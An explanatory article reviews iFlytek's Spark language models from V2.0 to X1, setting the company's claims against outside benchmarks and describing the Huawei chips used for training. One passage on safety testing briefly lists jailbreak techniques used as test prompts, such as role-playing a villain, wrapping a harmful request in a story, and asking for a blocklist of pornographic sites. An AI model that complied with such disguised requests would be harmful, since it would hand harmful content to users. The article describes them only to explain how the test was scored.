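# iFlytek Spark: the model releases from V2.0 to the X1 reasoning model

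## What Spark is, and the 2023 releases: V2.0 and V3.0

iFlytek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company with its headquarters in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. It made its name in speech recognition and speech synthesis, and it also sells hardware, including a learning tablet for schoolchildren. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on its Entity List over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American firms need a licence to sell controlled technology to a company on that list.

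Spark (Xinghuo in Chinese) is iFlytek's family of large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents or write code. iFlytek launched the first version on 6 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and called the chatbot built on it SparkDesk. At the launch, the company's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, had Spark assess a student's essay, write company emails and make up stories from spoken prompts. *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October* (Zhao, 2023) reports that Liu set a deadline of 24 October for Spark to be better than ChatGPT in Chinese and about as good in English. Liu said Spark was already ahead in Chinese on text generation, knowledge questions and mathematics.

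"ChatGPT" here meant GPT-3.5, the model behind the original chatbot. OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so Liu was promising to catch up with OpenAI's older model.

iFlytek scores Spark on seven abilities of its own choosing. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* lists them as text generation, language understanding, knowledge questions, logical reasoning, mathematics, coding and multimodal ability, meaning work with images, sound or video as well as text. Nearly every claim that the company has made for Spark since then uses this scheme, and outside testers divide the field differently, so their results need some translation before they bear on what iFlytek said.

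### V2.0, August 2023

V2.0 came out on 15 August 2023. Its main additions were in coding and multimodal work, two areas where Liu had not claimed a lead over ChatGPT in May. CGTN's *Chinese firm iFLYTEK launches new version of AI language model* (2023) lists five coding functions: writing code from a description, completing code that a programmer has begun, correcting errors, explaining existing code, and generating unit tests, which are short programs that check whether one piece of a larger program works as it should. Spark could also read and analyse pictures, produce images, and turn ancient poems into pictures and short videos. TechNode reported that iFlytek launched a programming assistant, iFlyCode, at the same event.

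Yu reports in *Cautious optimism surrounds iFlytek's Spark Desk v2.0* that, in early testing of the coding upgrade, programmers could use up to 30% of the generated code directly, and that iFlytek said this would make coding 30% more efficient. Neither figure is very informative, because the first is a maximum, which leaves at least 70% of the code needing edits or unusable, and the second is a forecast. Both figures concern programmers with and without Spark, so they don't show how it compares with ChatGPT. Liu made only the general claim that Spark was now comparable to ChatGPT. iFlytek's shares fell 8.63% after the launch, though Yu mentions other possible reasons, including Liu's sale of shares to repay debt and a plan by China Mobile, a major shareholder, to reduce its stake.

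*AlignBench* (2023), a benchmark from outside iFlytek, tested V2.0 and GPT-3.5 on Chinese-language questions. GPT-4 graded each answer out of ten by comparing it with a reference answer, which counted as an eight. V2.0 scored 5.74 overall, compared with 6.08 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.53 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Spark ranked seventh of 17 models.

"Comparable to ChatGPT" is a fair description of the language half of that test, where V2.0 averaged 6.76 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 6.82. In advanced Chinese understanding, which draws on Chinese culture and history, Spark scored 6.97 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 5.81 and was slightly above GPT-4. V2.0 was weaker at reasoning. In mathematics it scored 4.71 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 5.68, although Liu had claimed the lead in that ability three months earlier. A GPT-4 grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, as *AlignBench* acknowledges,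 but that would not easily explain why Spark won on Chinese understanding and lost on mathematics.

Spark did better in Chinese rankings from that summer. In August 2023, MIT Technology Review China put 600 questions to the country's leading models and had the answers reviewed blind. Spark ranked first in six of eight categories and was named the "smartest" domestic model, according to China Daily, which cites the Xinhua news agency. It is uncertain which version was tested. *SuperCLUE* (2023), a Chinese-language benchmark from July, used V1.5, and V2.0 came out only in mid-August. V1.5 seems likelier because the test would have taken time to run, but this is inferred only from the dates. The test compared only Chinese models, so it doesn't show whether the promise about ChatGPT was met.

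The same goes for a 500-question ranking from a Xinhua research centre, which also put Spark first, ahead of Baidu, SenseTime and Alibaba, according to China Daily's *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models* (2023). South China Morning Post's *Baidu's Ernie Bot tops Chinese large language model rankings* reported that the Xinhua Institute, another body tied to Xinhua, ranked Baidu's Ernie Bot first, ahead of Spark, and found that even Ernie Bot trailed GPT-3.5. Two think tanks under the same news agency disagreed on the best Chinese model, which suggests that any single ranking from 2023 deserves limited weight.

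Until September 2023, only selected users had access to Spark. According to Ma (2023), in *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public*, iFlytek opened it to the general public on 5 September, after the authorities approved the service. A first wave of eight models, including those of Baidu and Douyin, had opened in late August, according to Li (2023), in *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin*.

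### V3.0, October 2023

iFlytek released V3.0 on 24 October 2023, the day that Liu had named in May, and declared the promise kept. The claim had two parts. In Chinese, V3.0 beat GPT-3.5 in six areas, among them text generation, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding, as both Caixin's *Iflytek Says Its Upgraded AI Model Outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* (2023) and Cao, in *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese*, report. The seventh ability was presumably the multimodal one, since GPT-3.5 handled only text. In English, Cao adds, V3.0 scored about the same as GPT-3.5 over 48 tasks. The figures shown on stage for English were 85.1% for Spark and 84.3% for GPT-3.5, according to Li, in *iFlytek and Huawei announced large-scale model to benchmark against GPT4*.

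Liu was more modest about GPT-4, saying that Chinese models still had a "real gap" to close. Li lists the weak points Liu named: reasoning over complex knowledge, learning quickly from a few examples, handling very long texts, and understanding text and images together. iFlytek planned to challenge GPT-4 in the first half of 2024, with training on Feixing-1, a platform of Huawei's Ascend chips that the two companies announced that day. Liu still called V3.0 the most capable of China's mainstream models, Feng reports in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*.

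As evidence, Liu cited a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research that rated V3.0 above ChatGPT overall. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model "Spark 3.0"* says Spark did especially well in education, healthcare and law. According to China Daily, the institute is an affiliate of the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet. The institute's focus on economics and its ties to the cabinet are good reasons to look for another organization's comparison of the Chinese and American models, though they don't prove its scores wrong.

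iFlytek's shares fell 9.97% that day, to 46.7 yuan, and Pandaily thought the most probable cause was a complaint by parents about the company's learning tablet, which, according to TechNode's *iFlytek claims its enhanced LLM is on par with GPT-3.5* (2023), allegedly contained an article critical of Mao Zedong. Neither outlet attributes the article to Spark, and Liu's response, to delete it and promise tighter control of the tablet's materials, fits stored teaching content better than a chatbot's output.

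### V3.0 in the Hong Kong tests

The most detailed outside test of V3.0 came from the University of Hong Kong's business school in January 2024. Jiang, Li and Miao (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, compared 14 models in Chinese on more than 1,700 questions, which they sent to each model through its programming interface. The questions fell into three groups:

- More than 200 open-ended prompts tested general language. Most came from ordinary users, and the team corrected typing errors but left the wording alone. A separate set of 80 logic and arithmetic problems also counted towards this group.
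- More than 1,300 multiple-choice questions covered school and university subjects. The school questions came mainly from the 2023 entrance examinations for senior secondary school. Many of the university ones came from unpublished papers, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.
- More than 200 prompts tested safety, some of them openly harmful and others written to get round a model's safeguards.

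At least 15 graders, all with a master's degree or higher, scored the open-ended and safety answers on a seven-point scale, with at least three marking each answer. The team converted these marks to a score out of 100. For the logic problems and the examinations, the score was the percentage correct. The team asked nine specialists from universities and industry how much each group should count, and averaged their replies to set the weights.

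| | Weight | Spark V3.0 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 40.56% | 72.61 | 72.96 | 80.60 | 82.59 |
| School and university subjects | 32.22% | 66.67 | 33.17 | 65.79 | 67.82 |
| Safety and responsibility | 27.22% | 66.61 | 62.72 | 59.00 | 67.25 |
| Composite | | 69.06 | 57.35 | 69.95 | 73.66 |

V3.0 came fifth, behind Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 (74.58), GPT-4 Turbo, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen 2 (72.97) and GPT-4. The two Chinese rivals were ahead by four to five and a half points, so V3.0 was not the most capable model in China, at least by January. But it led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 11.7 points, which appears to confirm what Liu had said in October.

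It is less handsome once the composite is taken apart. Spark's total is

72.61 × 0.4056 + 66.67 × 0.3222 + 66.61 × 0.2722 = 29.45 + 21.48 + 18.13 = 69.06,

and the same sum for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 29.59 + 10.69 + 17.07 = 57.35. Subtract one from the other and general language contributes −0.14 points to Spark's lead, safety 1.06, and the subject examinations 10.79. More than nine-tenths of the lead comes from multiple-choice examinations in Chinese.

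GPT-3.5 Turbo's examination results are strange. It answered 25.73% of the school questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give, but did better on the harder university questions (40.60%). Spark scored 72.21% on the school questions and 61.12% on the university ones. A small Chinese-adapted version of Meta's Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, scored 51.27% on the school questions, twice GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo easily beat it on general language.

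The content of the questions may be part of the explanation. The team warns that some questions lean towards Chinese material, especially in geography, history and philosophy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 17% in both school geography and school history. But it also scored only 21% in chemistry, which doesn't vary by country. A fault in how it read the questions or formatted its answers would also fit the pattern, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

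To cancel Spark's lead, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have needed about 69.5% on the subject examinations, more than GPT-4 Turbo scored. The order of the two models is therefore fairly secure under these weights, but the size of the gap is less so. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had matched the small Llama model on those examinations, Spark's lead would have shrunk from 11.7 points to about 7.6.

In general language, the two models nearly tied overall but differed widely on some tasks. Spark won only two of the nine, but it was much better at both summarising (76.79 against 61.05) and logic and arithmetic (63.75 against 48.75, or twelve more problems solved out of 80). GPT-3.5 Turbo won the other seven, some by trivial margins, as in free question-answering and creative writing. It was far ahead in conversations of more than one turn, which matter for Spark because most people met it as a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo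 scored 92.14 on that task and Spark 76.43, tenth among the 14 models.

Jiang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had trained further on human preferences, to compare pairs of answers on four of the open-ended tasks. It ranked GPT-4 Turbo first, GPT-3.5 Turbo second and Spark third. The team suspected that this grader was still biased towards GPT-3.5 Turbo, because it had ranked that model above GPT-4. However, human graders had also ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Spark in all four tasks.

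Under iFlytek's own scheme, the January test supports the claim for logical reasoning and, with the reservation about GPT-3.5 Turbo's examination scores, for mathematics and knowledge. It does not support the claim for text generation, where the two models were level at best. It provides no evidence on coding, because the team set no programming tasks and the university computer science questions in the examinations were multiple choice. The test also had no image questions.

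Spark finished 0.89 points behind GPT-4, close enough that the team placed both models in the second tier. GPT-4 scored eight points higher on general language, but Spark stayed close overall because of safety, where GPT-4 came tenth. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a later and separate evaluation, ranked the models in much the same order, with 66.15 for an early GPT-4, 65.62 for V3.0 and a score below 60 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

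Spark's best category was safety, where it ranked third overall, behind Ernie Bot 4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and first on prompts written to get round safeguards. Such a prompt might ask the model to play a villain, wrap a harmful request inside a story, or ask which pornographic sites to block in order to obtain a list of them. Spark scored 66.10 on these prompts, Ernie Bot 4 65.38 and GPT-4 53.75. Graders gave one mark for recognising and refusing the danger and another for offering the user something constructive, so a model that refused curtly lost points even if it said nothing harmful.

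All of this was in Chinese. Liu had also promised parity in English, but Spark did worse there. In February 2024 the same group published *英文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (Jiang, Miao and Li, 2024), a test of 16 models on new English questions. The twelve graders all had doctorates and native-level English. V3.0 scored 61.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.3, according to figures later published in a peer-reviewed journal (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2025, *AI Development and Innovation*). Spark came eleventh, below the average of 66.25, and trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three groups of questions.

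iFlytek's 85.1% against 84.3% came from a different set of tasks, and both results can be correct for the questions asked. But a lead of 0.8 points on the developer's own test is thin evidence beside a deficit of 8.8 points on somebody else's. Spark did have one good result in English, a 79 for giving advice in described everyday situations, close to the leading models. Its safety record did not carry over. The model that had come first in Chinese at resisting disguised prompts was now one of five whose safety, in the view of Jiang and colleagues, needed improvement.

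## V3.5 and V4.0: the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024

iFlytek's next target, for 2024, was GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that came out in November 2023. Training a rival to that model takes thousands of AI chips working together for months, and US rules kept iFlytek from buying the best ones from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

### Feixing-1

iFlytek used Feixing-1 to get around this. In its annual report (科大讯飞, *2023 年年度报告*, 2024), iFlytek describes Feixing-1, which it opened with Huawei on 24 October 2023, as a Chinese-made platform of 10,000 cards, the circuit boards that carry the AI chips. It was meant to be big enough to train a trillion-parameter model. Several hundred people from the two companies worked on it. Part of their job was to tune the operator library, the basic routines, such as matrix multiplication, that the chips run repeatedly during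 training.

The platform also needed networking and storage. Huawei, which sells the storage, puts its capacity at tens of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storage matters because large clusters often fail. Huawei says a cluster with thousands of cards has a fault about once a day and must then reload its last saved state before training can resume. Reloading used to take at least 15 minutes and now takes one. The difference is about 21 hours over 90 days, or 1% of the total time, which is a modest gain by itself. Frequent saving probably helps more, because a fault also destroys whatever the cluster has computed since the last save.

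iFlytek gives the US restrictions as its reason for building all this. By its own count, Washington has put it on the Entity List twice. Live Science's *New Chinese AI model 'better than industry leader' in key metrics* names the chips that were out of reach: Nvidia's A100, on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT, and the later H100 and H200. Doing without them cost money. In 科大讯飞's *2024 年半年度报告摘要* (2024), the summary of its half-year report, iFlytek put its extra spending on model research, independence from foreign suppliers and new applications at more than 650 million yuan for the first half of 2024. It lost 401 million yuan in those six months, after a profit of 74 million a year earlier, though lower investment gains also played a part.

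V3.5 was the first Spark model trained on Feixing-1. Training took over 90 days, according to CGTN's *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas* (2024), and iFlytek used only Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024). iFlytek released V3.5 only 98 days after Feixing-1 opened, which leaves about a week for all other work unless training began before the official opening. That is quite possible, because a company may well use a cluster before officially opening it.

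iFlytek's press release called V3.5 the first foundation model trained on a domestic computing platform. The annual report has a narrower version, the first such model open to the general public, which is easier to defend. Nobody outside the two companies appears to have checked the training hardware. Huawei does confirm that iFlytek trained Spark on Feixing-1, but it has equipment to sell.

### V3.5, January 2024

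iFlytek released V3.5 on 30 January 2024. Of its seven abilities, it claimed a lead over GPT-4 Turbo in two, language understanding and mathematics. It put V3.5's coding at 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's level and its multimodal understanding at 91% of that of GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, according to iFLYTEK's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It gave no comparison there for text generation, knowledge questions or logical reasoning.

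The company claimed a third lead, in voice interaction, which isn't one of the seven. Its evidence was a separate speech model released the same day. In iFlytek's own tests, it recognised speech better than OpenAI's Whisper V3 in 37 languages. Its most lifelike synthetic voices scored 4.5 out of 5 in listener ratings of naturalness. Speech is iFlytek's oldest business, so a lead there is believable, but it has little bearing on whether Spark could reason or write as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

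The percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A model at 91% of its rival's level might have scored 82 against 90 or 41 against 45, and a buyer would judge those two models very differently. TechNode pointed out that iFlytek had not specified its judging criteria or which kinds of input the multimodal figure covered.

Some coverage put V3.5 ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in areas where iFlytek's own figures showed it behind. Live Science reported that V3.5 outpaced GPT-4 Turbo in coding, citing the Shanghai outlet Shine, and that Liu had called it "marginally better" at multimodal tasks. Live Science also explained the multimodal claim as skill in converting one kind of input into another, such as a text prompt into a picture, but the 91% figure covered only understanding. City News Service's *AI model boasting GPT-4-like capabilities makes debut* (2024), a Shanghai report from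 the day of the launch, correctly gave the figures as over 90% of GPT-4's level in both coding and multimodal understanding.

iFlytek's annual report for 2023 contains a better guide to how the company itself saw V3.5. It gives the model's size as on the order of 100 billion parameters, a tenth of what Feixing-1 was supposed to handle, and adds that a larger Spark model, intended as the answer to GPT-4, was still in training. That was in April 2024, three months after the headlines about beating GPT-4 Turbo.

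As outside evidence, iFlytek cited a January 2024 report by the Guoyan Institute that judged Spark the best model in China overall. The company had also used an earlier rating by the institute for V3.0. V3.5 came out on January 30, so the institute almost certainly tested an older version. The University of Hong Kong, by contrast, had placed V3.0 behind two Chinese rivals.

iFlytek updated V3.5 again on 26 April, letting the model take in long documents, mixed text and images, and long recordings. It also added a feature that could copy a voice from a single spoken sentence.

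### V4.0, June 2024

iFlytek released V4.0 on 27 June, three days before Liu's deadline for challenging GPT-4. The claim was wider this time. According to Ma (2024), in *iFlytek unveils upgraded LLM that 'outperforms GPT-4 Turbo'*, Liu said that V4.0 was ahead in text generation, language understanding, knowledge questions, logical reasoning and mathematics. Dong (2024) reports that it still trailed in the other two, coding and multimodal ability.

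Whether this amounts to parity depends partly on how one Chinese verb is translated. In its Chinese half-year summary, iFlytek uses *duibiao*, which can mean to match a rival or only to measure oneself against it. Dong writes that iFlytek "benchmarked" V4.0 against GPT-4 Turbo. In its English annual report, iFlytek chose the stronger sense and wrote that V4.0 "matches up comprehensively", which is hard to reconcile with admitted deficits in two of seven areas.

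GPT-4 Turbo was also no longer OpenAI's newest model. Dong and Caixin's *Iflytek Challenges OpenAI With New Version* (2024) both describe it as OpenAI's best, but OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May. iFlytek claimed one narrow lead over GPT-4o that summer. *星火大模型 V4.0 全面突破，AI+赛道业绩增速亮眼* (熊, 2024), a stock analyst's note based on company announcements, reports that V4.0 was better at reading text in images in fields such as finance, medicine and law. This is compatible with V4.0 having weaker multimodal ability overall, since reading a scanned contract is a much narrower task than interpreting pictures in general.

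The other headline was that V4.0 ranked first on eight international test sets. iFLYTEK mentioned only those eight in its English press release. According to the half-year summary, there were 12 sets, ten in English and two in Chinese, and V4.0 beat GPT-4 Turbo on eight of them but not on the other four.

iFlytek named five of the 12 in that summary. HumanEval, from OpenAI, asks a model to write short Python functions and runs them to see if they work. WinoGrande, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, has sentences that a reader can complete correctly only with common sense. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. The two Chinese sets, C-Eval and CMMLU, are collections of multiple-choice examination questions across dozens of subjects. The summary doesn't identify the other seven, or which eight V4.0 won.

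V4.0 must have beaten GPT-4 Turbo on at least six of the ten English test sets, because at most two of its eight wins were on Chinese ones. That would be a striking change from V3.0, which had lost even to GPT-3.5 Turbo in English in the Hong Kong test. V4.0 may have improved that much, but the questions in a public test set, and often the answers, circulate online and can end up in a model's training data, where they raise its score without making it more capable.

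The list of rivals is vague too. iFlytek names only GPT-4 Turbo in the summary. Ma mentions "domestic models" and 熊 mentions other international ones, without saying which. A first-place ranking means little if readers don't know which models were compared. Dong notes that on the day of the launch, Alibaba's Qwen-2 reached the top of the open-model ranking run by Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

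Liu told the audience that the gap with OpenAI would "widen again", possibly to more than a year, once GPT-5 came out, because OpenAI was training a larger model for longer and on more data.

### V4.0 Turbo, October 2024

Four months later, on 24 October, iFlytek released V4.0 Turbo and claimed to have closed the two remaining gaps. It now put Spark above GPT-4 Turbo in all seven abilities and above GPT-4o in mathematics and coding. Set side by side, the year's claims against GPT-4 Turbo look like this:

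| Ability | V3.5 (January) | V4.0 (June) | V4.0 Turbo (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | no figure | ahead | ahead |
| Language understanding | ahead | ahead | ahead |
| Knowledge questions | no figure | ahead | ahead |
| Logical reasoning | no figure | ahead | ahead |
| Mathematics | ahead | ahead | ahead, also of GPT-4o |
| Coding | 96% | behind | ahead, also of GPT-4o |
| Multimodal ability | 91% (of GPT-4V) | behind | ahead |

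V4.0 Turbo also came first on nine of 14 public test sets, which covered comprehension, reasoning, examinations, mathematics, science and code. This time China Daily names the rivals, which were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nine of 14 is a slightly smaller share than the eight of 12 in June, but the rivals were stronger, so this result is more impressive if the scores are right. However, iFlytek had changed the collection by at least two sets since June, and a developer that picks its own tests can favour ones that suit its model, even unintentionally.

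The seven-ability claims rest on what China Daily calls "back-to-back tests based on real data", not on those public sets. "Back-to-back" is almost certainly a literal translation of *bei kao bei*, a Chinese expression for two parties who work without seeing what the other is doing. Here it would mean that the people who wrote the questions kept them from the people who trained the model, and "real data" suggests questions drawn from actual use. If iFlytek did this properly, the method solves the problem with public test sets, because a model cannot have memorised questions that were not in its training data.

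To repeat a test, an outsider needs the questions, the instructions given to each model, the marking rules and the exact versions compared. iFlytek had published none of these with its headline results. Publishing the questions would let others check the scores, but the questions might then end up in the next Spark model's training data. The usual solution is for someone with no model of their own to write the questions and keep them private, which is roughly what the University of Hong Kong did in 2025.

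### The Hong Kong tests of 2025

The first of these tests appeared in August 2025. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues compared 36 models on reasoning problems in Chinese. They wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions and took the rest from recent university entrance examinations and established test sets. A team of 38 postgraduates marked the answers for accuracy, logical coherence and conciseness.

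Half of the score came from basic logic: drawing a conclusion from premises, generalising from cases, and finding the most likely explanation for a set of facts. The other half came from reasoning in context, which covered common sense, school and university subjects, decisions under uncertainty, and ethical dilemmas.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, then tested models released up to September on two harder kinds of problem. One kind paired a picture with a written question, such as how many actual cats were in a photograph. The other came from mathematical olympiads, and three former members of olympiad training teams marked the solutions. The Spark model in both studies was Spark 4.0 Ultra.

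| | Spark 4.0 Ultra | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Basic logic | 77 | 87 |
| Common sense | 91 | 98 |
| School and university subjects | 71 | 65 |
| Decisions under uncertainty | 75 | 87 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 76 | 78 |
| Reasoning total | 77.5 | 84.5 |
| Images and text | 68 | 84 |
| Olympiad problems | 12 | 12 |

Spark finished joint 28th of 36 on the reasoning test. That ranking is a harsh comparison because 14 of the 36 were reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, and iFlytek's own reasoning model, X1, wasn't included. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it dates from 2024 and, like Spark, is a general-purpose model. GPT-5, which Liu had expected to reopen the gap, scored 91.5.

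It is unclear which release Spark 4.0 Ultra corresponds to. The name places it in the V4.0 generation, but neither the Hong Kong team nor iFlytek's annual report explains how it relates to V4.0 or V4.0 Turbo. ijiwei, a Chinese technology news site, reports that iFlytek upgraded V4.0 Turbo after its launch, on 15 January 2025, improving its mathematics with training data generated by X1. iFlytek now compared it with the latest GPT-4o in all seven abilities. If 4.0 Ultra is the original V4.0, the team's tests bear on the June claims, and iFlytek had admitted a deficit with images. If it is some form of V4.0 Turbo, they bear on the bolder claims of October.

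iFlytek's claim to lead GPT-4 Turbo in logical reasoning, made in both June and October, looks weak on either reading. The Hong Kong team didn't test GPT-4 Turbo in 2025, so its results can't refute the claim outright. But for the claim to hold on these questions, GPT-4 Turbo would have had to score below 77, when its successor scored 87. That is possible, but it is a large gap to assume in iFlytek's favour.

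Testing in Chinese should have helped Spark, since V3.0 had done far better in Chinese than in English. Nine other Chinese general-purpose models also scored higher on the reasoning test, among them ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro (90.5) and DeepSeek-V3 (85). The tests did not cover English, where iFlytek had claimed at least six wins over GPT-4 Turbo in June.

The claims about knowledge and mathematics hold up better. Spark beat GPT-4o by six points on school and university subjects, and the newer GPT-4.1 by one. In one sample question, a line *ax* + *by* + *c* = 0, where *b* is the average of *a* and *c*, cuts the circle *x*² + *y*² + 4*y* − 1 = 0 at two points, and the model has to find the shortest possible distance between them. It must notice that the line always passes through (1, −2), because *a* − 2*b* + *c* = 0. The rest is routine geometry. That point is at distance 1 from the centre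 of the circle, whose radius is √5, so the shortest distance is 2√(5 − 1) = 4.

The subject score only partly supports the October 2024 claim that Spark was better than GPT-4o at mathematics, because the score combines mathematics with other disciplines. Jiang and colleagues also don't state how many questions they set, so the six-point lead is less reliable than it looks. As with V3.0, familiarity with the Chinese curriculum may explain some of the lead.

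Spark and GPT-4o both scored 12 on the olympiad problems, while the best model, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, scored 48. Spark's solutions were a little more coherent than GPT-4o's (11 against 8) and a little less inventive (14 against 19), but both models failed nearly everything, so the test was too hard to show which was better. Neither study had a separate category for programming, so only iFlytek's figures support the claim that Spark had overtaken GPT-4o in coding.

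The widest gap was in images. Spark scored 68, joint 28th of the 32 models that could take this part, and GPT-4o came sixth with 84. Spark's score was 81% of GPT-4o's, lower than the 91% iFlytek had claimed for V3.5 against the older GPT-4V. If 4.0 Ultra is a form of V4.0 Turbo, the October claim to have passed GPT-4 Turbo in multimodal ability looks doubtful. According to ijiwei, V4.0 Turbo had come well ahead of the leading Chinese and foreign products in iFlytek's January 2025 comparison tests of recognising text in images such as medical reports, contracts, handwritten formulas and complicated tables. Spark may well be good at that, but most of the Hong Kong questions tested other skills, such as understanding the point of a cartoon or the physics behind a diagram.

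## X1 and its successors: the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

In September 2024, a month before iFlytek released V4.0 Turbo, OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The V-series models could also write out their steps, but they usually went straight through to an answer and tended not to correct early mistakes. In October iFlytek previewed three methods for its own reasoning model: very long chains of reasoning, tree search and self-checking.

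To see what each method adds, suppose a model has to find all positive whole numbers *x* and *y* for which *x*² − *y*² = 45.

- With a long chain of reasoning, the model rewrites the equation as (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*) = 45, lists the ways to split 45 into two factors (1 × 45, 3 × 15 and 5 × 9), and solves each case in turn.
- With tree search, it tries more than one route and drops the poor ones. One branch might test values of *x* one after another, with no obvious place to stop, while another factorises and finishes in three cases.
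- With self-checking, it puts its answers (23 and 22, 9 and 6, 7 and 2) back into the equation, where a slip in the arithmetic would show up.

iFlytek also trained the model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its answer with the known one, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works best where a program can easily mark the answer, which may be why mathematics was so prominent in iFlytek's first claims for the new model.

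The extra steps make answers slower and more expensive. In the Hong Kong reasoning test of August 2025, Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, produced about 31 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each token of the question. It took an average of 128 seconds to answer, compared with five seconds for GPT-4o.

### X1 from January to July 2025

iFlytek launched X1 on 15 January 2025, five days before R1 came out. Its researchers showed X1 solving problems from China's university entrance examination, school olympiads and the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions to a paper. They said that X1 had beaten o1 in some recent tests, according to Liu Jiaxin, in *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model*. The tests ran from school and university mathematics to the AIME and MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems. iFlytek also ranked X1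 first in China for mathematics in Chinese.

Liu Jiaxin gives no scores and doesn't name the tests that X1 won. These details matter because one more correct answer on a single AIME paper adds almost seven percentage points, whereas a lead on MATH 500 would be harder to attribute to chance.

X1 went into use in education and medicine straight away. About a hundred pilot areas reported that it was good at finding several solutions to one problem, which is useful to teachers. In medicine, iFlytek said X1 was 90% accurate in assisting specialist diagnosis and in checking complex patient records. The significance of that figure depends on how serious the errors were and how well doctors would have done on the same cases.

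On 3 March iFlytek announced an upgrade to X1. According to datayuan's *Iflytek completed the X1 upgrade of Spark deep inference large model*, the upgraded model matched o1 and R1 in mathematics and led in Chinese mathematical tasks, with 70 billion parameters compared with R1's 671 billion. A medical version of X1 came out the same day.

X1 has fewer parameters than R1 but may use more computation per token. R1 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, in this case about 37 billion parameters. If X1 uses all of its 70 billion, as a model without that design does, it does nearly twice as much arithmetic per token as R1. It would still need far less memory, so a hospital running the model on its own machines could buy fewer chips.

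With the next upgrade, on 20 April, iFlytek made the broader claim that X1 now matched o1 and R1 in overall performance, according to a company post described in The Star's *No need for Nvidia*. *iFlytek claims its latest LLM rivals OpenAI and DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) lists improvements in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning, text generation, language understanding and knowledge questions. The list leaves out only one of iFlytek's usual seven abilities, multimodal ability, where the V series had been weakest in outside tests, so "overall" seems to have meant overall in text. Neither report gives a score. OpenAI had released o3, a stronger reasoning model than o1, four days earlier, so iFlytek was again comparing X1 with a model that OpenAI had just replaced.

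In July iFlytek turned to reducing false statements and adding languages. Self-checking catches only some false statements. A model can find a wrong sign by rechecking its algebra, but if it has learned a wrong date or invents a court case, it may have no better source to check against.

### Training on the Ascend 910B

iFlytek and Huawei began developing X1 together in June 2024, according to tech360.tv. One obstacle was the limited bandwidth between Chinese chips, meaning the rate at which they can pass data to each other.

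Training reasoning models strains those links more than training earlier models did. An ordinary language model learns from existing text, which the chips process in parallel while regularly exchanging their corrections to the parameters. In trial-and-error training, the model must first generate the text it will learn from. The chips produce thousands of long solutions, a program marks them, and the parameters change. The new parameters must then reach every chip that will generate the next round. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model is 140 gigabytes. The solutions also differ in length, so some chips sit idle until the slowest finish, unless the software gives them other work.

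On an earnings call, iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that at the end of 2024 Huawei's Ascend 910B had been only 20% as efficient as Nvidia's chips at training reasoning models, and that it had since reached nearly 80%. Trivium China's *iFlyTek announces reasoning model trained entirely on domestic chips* (2025) dates the call to 22 April.

In *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post report from the same year, Ben Jiang writes that Liu was comparing the 910B with Nvidia's A800, at least on that occasion, and that its training efficiency had risen from 25% of the A800's to 73%. The two pairs of figures are close enough that they could describe the same progress, perhaps measured on different tasks.

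The A800 is a weak standard of comparison. Nvidia made it for China after the US restricted sales of the A100, a chip from 2020, and gave it slower links to other chips to comply with the rules. Links between chips were also what had troubled iFlytek and Huawei. By 2025 Nvidia's newest chips were two generations ahead. The 910B made real progress by going from a quarter to about three-quarters of the A800's efficiency in a few months, but it was still far behind the chips that American developers were using.

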